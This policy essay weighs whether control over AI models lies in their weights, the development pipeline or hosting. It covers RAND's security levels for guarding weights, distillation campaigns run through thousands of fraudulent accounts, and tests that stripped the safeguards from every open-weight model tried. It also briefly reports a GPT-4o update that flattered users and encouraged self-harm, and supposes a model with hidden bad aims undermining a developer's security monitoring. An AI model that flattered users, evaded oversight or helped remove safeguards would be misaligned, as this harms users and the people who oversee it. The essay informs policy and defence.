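# Where control over AI models lies: in the weights or in the development pipeline

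## Weights, pipelines and the kinds of control

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. The development pipeline is the organisation and the continuing work of gathering data and training, testing and releasing new versions of the model. Whether control lies in the weights or the pipeline matters to governments because a law to protect model files would differ from one to supervise developers or one to regulate the companies and machines that run models.

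After a US government order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the developer, Anthropic, switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A similar order would have little effect on gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository for models, at more than three million a month.

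### What weights are, and what it takes to use them

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). What the model has learned is stored only in its weights.

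A model's weights file does nothing by itself. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article that examines AI systems component by component, lists what else is needed to run the model: the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), inference code (the program that carries an input through the network and turns the result into an answer), and hardware, normally graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. Companies usually add a system prompt (standing instructions in plain text) and filters on inputs and outputs, but the model will run without them.

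Code is rarely the obstacle to running an open model. Meta, for example, supplies inference code with its Llama models, though not the training code. Hardware can be an obstacle, because a model with 120 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills 240 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, cuts that to 60 gigabytes at four bits, usually with some loss of quality. Nobel and colleagues point out that an open model which only a few proprietary chip clusters can serve "remains effectively constrained by the closed compute layer beneath it".

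An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for models whose developers also release the training code and data. Most developers do not release these. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own or rented machines, and users reach the model over the internet. The two categories can overlap, because any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and offer it as a service.

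### The pipeline, stage by stage

Developers and hired data workers start by collecting text, images and other material, removing duplicates and harmful items, and formatting the rest for training. They license some of this material. Nobel and colleagues cite press reporting that large AI companies spend $25 million to $50 million or more on licences for proprietary datasets. This stage produces a training set and the code used to filter it. Developers seldom publish either, even when they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues add that model cards, which describe a model at release, often omit how much data the developer filtered out, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another.

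Next, in pretraining, the developer runs the training set through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. After the run, the developer also has checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run), the training code, and a record of what went wrong. Some developers of open-weight models publish the base model's weights, but the training code and the record normally stay in the company.

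Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs, as judged by people or, for mathematics and code, by an automatic check. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as highly labour-intensive, and they report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models. This matters for control because a developer can release the finished weights without the examples, human judgments and reward tests that produced them, as usually happens in an open release.

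Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model meets their specification. Evaluation produces benchmark scores, reports from testers who tried to break the safeguards, and much private knowledge of the model's weaknesses. Companies publish only some of this. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5, for example, gives the conclusion of the safeguard testing without the test record. According to Anthropic, internal and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal way around them.

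The developer then decides who gets access to the model and in what form. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes release, which gives others the weights and code, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. A company can deploy a model to millions of people without releasing it. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, ranging from a fully closed model, through an app, a programming interface (API), an API that allows fine-tuning and downloadable weights, to weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places its critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. The developer keeps some operational control before that point and has none after it. After an open release, other people hold copies of the weights under a licence,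 whereas users of a closed deployment get a service under a contract.

Serving is the day-to-day running of the model for users. The same weights can support different products. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes Mythos as the underlying model and Fable 5 as a version with safeguards that keep users away from the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Serving generates usage logs, account records and filter settings, and providers treat nearly all of this as private. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

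Monitoring draws on those logs, on user complaints and on outside tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and external evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Monitoring produces a list of known faults and misuses, and companies publish selected incidents from it. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable view of how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists partial substitutes, such as watermarks in the weights and methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from. These help trace a copy once somebody has found it, but they do not stop anyone from running it.

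The developer uses what it learns to build the next version. Often it fine-tunes the existing model further without repeating pretraining, so capabilities build up over successive rounds. At longer intervals, it does a new pretraining run. Either way, the developer gets a new set of weights and, less visibly, a staff that has been through the whole process again. Nobel and colleagues stress that information from one component shapes the later development of others, and that a company controlling several components multiplies its advantage through these feedback loops.

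### Five powers over a model

"Control" covers at least five separate things that a person or organisation may be able to do with a model:

- run it, and get answers without asking anyone;
- exclude others, that is, keep them from running it;
- alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it for a new purpose or stripping out its safeguards;
- withdraw it, so that nobody can use it any longer;
- produce its successor.

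Excluding particular people from using a model is different from withdrawing the model as a whole. The June order demanded that foreign nationals be excluded, but Anthropic withdrew the model because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen copy of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The provider; customers only send requests | Anyone with suitable hardware | The thief, given hardware and working code; the developer still runs the original |
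| Exclude | The provider | Almost nobody; a licence restrains those who respect it | The thief, while the copy stays secret; the developer only on its own service |
| Alter | The provider; customers only where it offers fine-tuning | Anyone with the skill and some computing power | The thief, for the copy; the developer, for the original |
| Withdraw | The provider, for everyone at once | Nobody; the developer and repositories can only stop offering it | The thief, for the copy, until it spreads; the developer can only close its own service |
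| Produce the successor | The developer | The developer; others need data, chips and staff of their own | The developer; the thief needs a pipeline of its own |

In the hosted column, one organisation normally holds everything, which is why one letter to one company was enough in June. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what that organisation can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The one gap in this control is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the hosted model's outputs and can acquire some of its abilities without access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation spreads existing capabilities faster but cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a stronger model to copy from.

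Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the power to run and alter it. It more or less destroys the powers to exclude users and to withdraw the model, since the developer loses them and downloaders don't gain them. The developer largely keeps the power to produce the successor. Some legal power to exclude also survives. According to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025), the Llama 4 licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. That can restrain a large firm with lawyers and a reputation, but it seems unlikely to deter anyone who wants the model for a crime.

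The column on theft is a deduction, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The main difference between a thief and a downloader would be that the thief may prefer secrecy. A state that stole a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) would have good reason not to share it, so the power to exclude others from the model would pass partly to that state instead of disappearing.

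As for the last row, holding weights does not provide the means to make better ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published strong open-weight models and plainly has the staff and the code. Yet Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. He may have had reasons to make the shortage sound severe to investors, but the gap is large enough that the point holds even if he exaggerated somewhat.

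### Three answers, and some arguments at cross purposes

There are three main answers to the question of where control lies.

On the weights view, whoever has the weights file controls the model, because a copy is enough to run it, change it and pass it on. Governments should therefore concentrate on protecting weights from theft and deciding which ones may be published or exported.

According to the pipeline view, the organisation that can keep making models has control, because any single weights file captures only one stage of ongoing work. Supporters of this view want governments to supervise what developers train and how they test it, and to set rules for what they must report.

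On the hosting and hardware view, control lies with whoever runs the model and owns the machines, because weights have no effect until someone runs them. Regulation would then naturally target hosting services, cloud companies, the chip supply, and the firms that build models into products.

People who hold these views sometimes disagree about facts, but quite often they are talking about different powers. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". A commentary in Tech Policy Press summarises his reasoning as the claim that nobody can monitor a model once its weights are public. His worry is about losing the power to exclude users or withdraw a model. Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, takes the other side in *Responsibility follows control*. He wants organisations to control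 their own infrastructure and data "instead of depending on a handful of providers", and has in mind the power to run and adapt a model. Both men can be right, because publishing weights removes the first kind of control and gives other people the second.

The word "open" is similarly ambiguous. Vivian Voss accepts that the French developer Mistral releases its flagship models under a permissive licence, but denies that this amounts to a fork, the programmer's term for taking over a project and continuing it independently. The licence covers the weights but not the training data or the pipeline. Someone who calls Mistral's models open because a hospital can run and alter them on its own computers does not contradict Voss, because the hospital still cannot build next year's model.

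*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a similar disagreement in export law. Many developers reason that the technology stays in the United States, so obligations should fall mainly on users and downstream access. Officials increasingly suspect that access is itself a transfer worth controlling. The developers are thinking about who possesses the weights, while the officials are thinking about who can use the model.

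*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports on two open letters from the summer of 2026 that show the same split. One defends open-weight models, which concerns who may run and alter existing models. The other calls for control over the pace of AI development, which concerns who may produce the next models and how fast. A person could consistently support both, even though they sound opposed.

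Buytaert accepts that release is effectively irreversible, and he reports that Amodei denies wanting a ban on open weights and favours mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. On his account, even after the different powers are distinguished, the two camps still disagree about when the danger justifies stopping a release. Buytaert would block one only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than shift access to another country or channel.

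## The case that control lies in the weights

The argument that control lies in the weights starts with how much they cost to produce. A developer spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, data and staff, and most of the value of that spending ends up in one file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND argues that rebuilding a frontier model from scratch takes chips, data and algorithmic improvements like those the developer used, while someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

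Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can use it without paying for the training, because the developer already has. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and a two-terabyte file crosses a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. The holder can then run the model on private machines, where the developer sees no logs and has no account to block, and can retrain it to do what the developer forbade. Once copies are circulating, nobody can recover them all.

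On this view, the theft and publication of weights matter most to who controls a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control once weights are published. A 2025 US export rule on closed weights rested on similar reasoning.

### The cost of training against the cost of running

A rough calculation shows how much a copy saves its holder. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To carry one token through the network, the computer does about two operations for each parameter (another name for a weight): a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires working backwards through the network to correct the weights, which takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters count:

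- training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- running FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on about 67 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Running it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 10^11 FLOP, for each token. The model must therefore process about 200 trillion tokens (2 × 10^25 / 10^11) before running it has used as much computing as training it. That is three times the number of training tokens, and under these two rules the ratio is the same for a model of any size because the number of parameters cancels out.

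A group that ran a billion tokens a day through a stolen copy of a model would need nearly 550 years to use as much compute as the original training did. Fine-tuning the copy on a billion tokens would also take relatively little compute, about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/67,000 of the original training.

The gap looks smaller in dollars but is still very wide. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated the computing needed to run such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million pays for at least 15 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens, which is a lot of text for a small group, would cost at most $50,000. These figures are from 2024. Chips also usually do less useful work per second when generating text than when training, a difference the FLOP count does not reflect.

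The calculation also leaves out the developer's experiments and failed runs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attributes most of AI companies' computing spending to experiments. A thief avoids all of these expenses, and so saves more than the formula gives.

But the advantage shrinks quickly for a company that wants to serve the public. At a trillion tokens a day, the example model reaches break-even in 200 days. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a paper on the economics of training small models from large ones, notes that a heavily used language model typically costs significantly more to run than to pretrain. The asymmetry therefore favours a criminal group or an intelligence agency with a narrow purpose much more than it favours a commercial rival, which would still have to obtain the machines to serve its users.

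### Guarding the file

If the weights are worth that much, the obvious policy is to keep people from stealing them. In a 2024 report, RAND researchers tried to work out what that would take. They interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories. They included a route only if they found evidence that attackers had used it somewhere, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Most of the routes have little to do with AI. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and, in the most extreme case, armed break-ins.

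RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states working on a top priority, and defined a security level to match each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
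| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Far fewer people with access, and software interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
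| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage off every network except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, because some necessary hardware did not exist and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for policies that rely on guarding the weights, because a commercial model has to be online to earn money.

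The levels summarise expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the upper levels, where the stakes are highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

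RAND had a practical reason for concentrating on weights as well as an economic one. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights are far larger, and few of the people who use them need to read the whole file, so a company can require them to use the model through an interface that doesn't release the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It identifies 44 routes of attack and no single object to secure, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It concludes that insights are harder to protect than weights.

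This supports the weights view only in part. It gives governments a good reason to start by protecting the weights file, which is easier to guard. But that doesn't make the file the source of control, and the same study treats leaked know-how as a way of losing a technological lead even when no weights leak.

#### The record so far

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues' finding of no publicly confirmed theft may still be true, because a leak can come from someone the developer trusted with a copy.

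The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of safety, though it is what one would expect if nobody had stolen anything. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the public never heard of the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about, and most long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

Outsiders have little information about how well companies now protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and closed models published by the research group FAR.AI, an outside specialist says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expects companies to increasingly keep the weights only in data centres. The specialist also gives a personal estimate of current security, because there is no public statement of it.

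Work on the top level has moved from describing it to setting requirements for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that builds on RAND's scale. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, doubts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will reach that level by themselves. He accepts that developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, but he argues that market forces won't produce enough security for society as a whole. This seems plausible, since a company whose weights are stolen loses sales, while other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

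### Publication and the loss of safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies, which is why RAND excluded open models from its study. The developer also gives up its safeguards, meaning the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and any filters around it.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the safety group Alice found that altered versions of open models from Meta and Google answered dangerous requests, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

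Both results show that a refusal trained into a published model restrains only users who leave it in place. Neither measures the resulting harm, which depends on what information the model can provide and what its user could have found elsewhere. A developer has more lasting influence before release, when it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in the Financial Times article that a model trained this way may be "naive", unable to recognise when someone is using it for harm.

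These worries became a political dispute in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Many technology companies then signed a letter in defence of open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published. The letter links American leadership in AI to an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, and says that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it rents out computers that customers use to run open models.

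Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic. He agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he maintained the central claim of the weights view, that developers can hardly guard or monitor an open model and cannot withdraw it. He also rejected the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a biological attack might take little time and widely available materials, while the defence takes years. He wants tests before release to settle the question for each model.

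Amodei, the best-known critic of irreversible release, only partly supports the weights view. Misuse of open models is his secondary concern. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression, and he calls it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army and the security services. He wants to counter that danger by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would limit the ability to produce models.

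### Distillation: capability without the file

The main objection to the weights view is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Distillation lets a competitor copy much of what the teacher can do without access to its weights.

At each step in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match those probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible, added up over all positions in the text:

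Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over every token v

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

A company's outside customers normally can't do this. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that hosted models don't expose the information it requires. Customers get only the finished text, so they train the student to predict that text one token at a time, minimising −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote.

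Suppose the teacher model gives "therefore" a probability of 70 per cent, "so" 20 per cent, and other words the rest. A student model trained with full access to the teacher gets all these probabilities from one example. If it is trained only on the teacher's text, it gets just the word that came up, perhaps "so". Over many examples the words appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so both methods train the student towards the same result, but training on text takes much more data. Providers also tend to hide the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, which is often the most useful part to train on.

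#### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

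The companies targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

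Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing it and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate and widely used method when developers apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where an illicit campaign ends and standard industry practice begins.

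None of the three companies had responded in public or to journalists when TechInformed reported the claims. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) reports that Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in a letter of 10 June to two US senators, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts in about six weeks. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

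The Chinese government first replied directly after further US accusations, over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model of July 2026. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second claim is easier to accept than the first, and neither addresses the account-level detail that Anthropic gave in February.

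#### How much the distillers gained

Lambert estimated that if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training. Lambert thought the collected data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but did not consider it crucial to these companies' success, and he called DeepSeek's share negligible.

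The volume of text can mislead, because its value depends on how good the student model already is and what its developer wants from it. On Lambert's own range, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, while Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model.

Epoch AI estimates more broadly that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold. It doubts that this closes a tenfold gap, which is about what separates some Chinese companies from the leading American ones. Part of its evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training on R1's outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3, and 62.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions where R1 scored 71.5. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored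 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 in science. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, so judging a distilled model by one benchmark may overestimate its abilities. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and its conclusion a weak guess.

Other practitioners think the gains from distillation are smaller, because distilled text mostly supplies examples at the start of post-training. Reinforcement learning comes later, and the model has to generate its own attempts for it. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the biggest gains in capability come from reinforcement learning, and that laboratories distil because paying human experts for the same data is slow and expensive.

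Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, similarly argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He adds that the best model is often not the best teacher. Kevin Xu, who visited the accused companies and writes the newsletter Interconnected, found them short of good data because China has no developed industry to supply it. He expects that ending distillation would set some of them back only temporarily.

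The Zyphra researcher and Lambert both have some stake in this question, since Zyphra also distils and Lambert builds open models partly from other models' outputs. But their reasoning is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, and no public evidence shows that distillation alone produces a frontier model.

#### The reply from the weights side

These estimates can support the view that control lies in the weights. If distillation gives a competitor only a head start, the weights still hold something that distillation cannot extract. According to Amodei's statement, distillation brings the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one, but not level with it or ahead of it. Someone who stole the weights would have the original model at once, without having to train a student model. The thief could also distil the model better than any customer could, because the thief would see every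 output probability and all the hidden reasoning, and could ask unlimited questions.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports such cases, and Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to internal distillation from Opus. He thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to pass the American frontier through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out. If a distiller adds good data and reinforcement learning of its own, there is no fixed limit on how well its model can perform, though it is then relying on much more than the teacher.

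Another reply is that the provider can detect distillation. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says it has since built tools to recognise such patterns and tightened its checks on new accounts. A company could also keep its best model for its own products or for selected customers. Lambert doubts that leading companies will stop selling general access, and thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely when it is spread across many accounts. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic also favours chip controls, arguing that distilling at scale takes advanced chips.

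These defences are reasonable, but they depend on who may open an account, what the provider logs, and who can buy the hardware, rather than on guarding a file. RAND had already included distillation in its list of 38 routes in 2024, and warned that it can succeed even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

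## The case that control lies in the development pipeline

The case for the pipeline starts from the fact that people who steal or distill a strong model depend on someone else to build it first. A weights file is the product of one round of development. Whoever runs the next round decides what the next model can do, which faults to fix, which safeguards to train in, and whether outsiders get the model.

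Several writers defend parts of this argument, each for a different purpose. The part about capability comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that builds language models for researchers. Its paper *Olmo 3*, which announced a model family in November 2025, describes a finished model as a snapshot of a long process. The paper argues that many meaningful changes require work deep inside the pipeline, because developers can best add specialist knowledge there.

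The argument about faults and safeguards comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. It argues that no model is safe by itself, because attackers keep finding new methods and somebody has to keep watching for them. It also describes dangers that inspecting a model would not reveal, such as a badly guarded algorithmic secret, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or a company that quietly abolishes its internal checks. A fault can also outlive the model it started in. If a developer uses a model with hidden bad aims to build other models or monitor the developer's security, the damage can spread to everything that follows. Ball now works for OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), so he has an interest in how governments treat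 large developers, though the paper predates that job.

As for release, Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says that an institution able to spread a resource can also "meter it". In March 2026, Rakuten launched Japan's largest model with some government funding, and the configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep the weights they have, but Chinese companies, and increasingly the Chinese government, decide whether to release another base model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the export rules Beijing drafted in October 2026 would restrict some larger future models but spare technology already in the public domain.

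This dependence is real but limited. Rakuten could build its next model on another developer's weights, and one company's refusal to publish weights matters much less while several others still publish theirs. The argument is strongest where one developer is well ahead, or where one government can stop a whole group of developers from publishing.

### What a release leaves out

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) remarked that the release of weights had received outsized attention. Releases encouraged this because most contained little besides weights, as *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first OLMo model, noted. ChinaTalk (2026) described the same practice among Chinese companies.

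Olmo 3 is the clearest exception. Ai2 published what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of code that went into the models. The table compares this with an ordinary open-weight release.

| Part of the pipeline | Olmo 3 | Ordinary open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Checkpoints from earlier stages | Published | Sometimes a base model, seldom more |
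| Training data | The exact mixes, and the larger pools behind them | Private |
| Code for filtering and removing duplicates | Published | Private |
| Problems and reward code for reinforcement learning | Published | Usually private |
| Tests used to steer development | Published, with tools for finding test questions in the training data | Usually only the final scores |
| Training logs | Published | Usually private |
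| Staff and computing power | Stay with Ai2 | Stay with the developer |

Some parts of the development pipeline, such as the proportions of the training mix, are more useful than they look. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the models of that name, describes a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, from which the team assembled a training mix of about 6 trillion. The team repeated some high-quality material and chose the proportions of the rest by experiment. Somebody who had the pool but not the mix would still have to work out those proportions.

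#### How tests steer the next model

Private evaluation suites help developers as much as private data does. A developer can't afford to train a full-size model on every candidate dataset, so it trains small ones and extrapolates. Small models mostly guess at random on hard questions, which makes their scores useless for choosing between datasets. Ettinger and colleagues instead measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

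bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Fewer bits per byte is better. Suppose a correct answer is 10 bytes long. A small model trained on one dataset gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits, or 1 bit per byte. The same model trained on another dataset gives it a probability of 1 in 32, which is 5 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. The model may answer incorrectly in both cases, but it evidently learned more from the second dataset. The team checked this kind of measure on 25 small models before relying on it, and used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to decide which tests to group together.

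None of this appears in the weights. Someone who downloads a model can see that it is good at mathematics, but not how its developers found the data that made it good, or which plausible ideas they tried and dropped.

#### Continuing a model from outside

Ai2's work after releasing Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of what it costs a developer that has the pipeline to improve a model. Ai2 resumed its best reinforcement-learning run and continued it for 21 days on 224 chips. That took about 113,000 chip-hours, or $226,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, which is about 8 per cent of the cost of the original 56 days of training. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

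An outsider with enough chips could have done the same, because Ai2 had published the problems, the reward code and the checkpoints. By contrast, Alibaba published the final weights of Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, but not its base model or training data. Anyone who wants to train it further has to find problems and write graders for them. They also can't tell whether Alibaba's data already contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such contamination can make meaningless rewards appear to work as well as correct ones, so that a researcher credits the new training with skills the model already had.

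Researchers still train Qwen models with this kind of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the leading open benchmarks for it all build on models with undisclosed data. Altering a model without its training data is therefore less reliable and harder to study, but still possible.

Publishing the whole pipeline does not produce the best model either. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think beat Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME problems, by 78.1 per cent to 70.9, but lost on a set of hard science questions, by 57.5 to 67.3. Interconnects' post on Olmo 3 says that "these aren't huge models". Ai2 has shown that a developer can publish nearly everything and stay competitive with open models of similar size, but not that a company with a frontier model and investors to repay would do so.

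#### The part that nobody can publish

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips. They say the figure covers applying a finished recipe, which the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, but not the research behind it.

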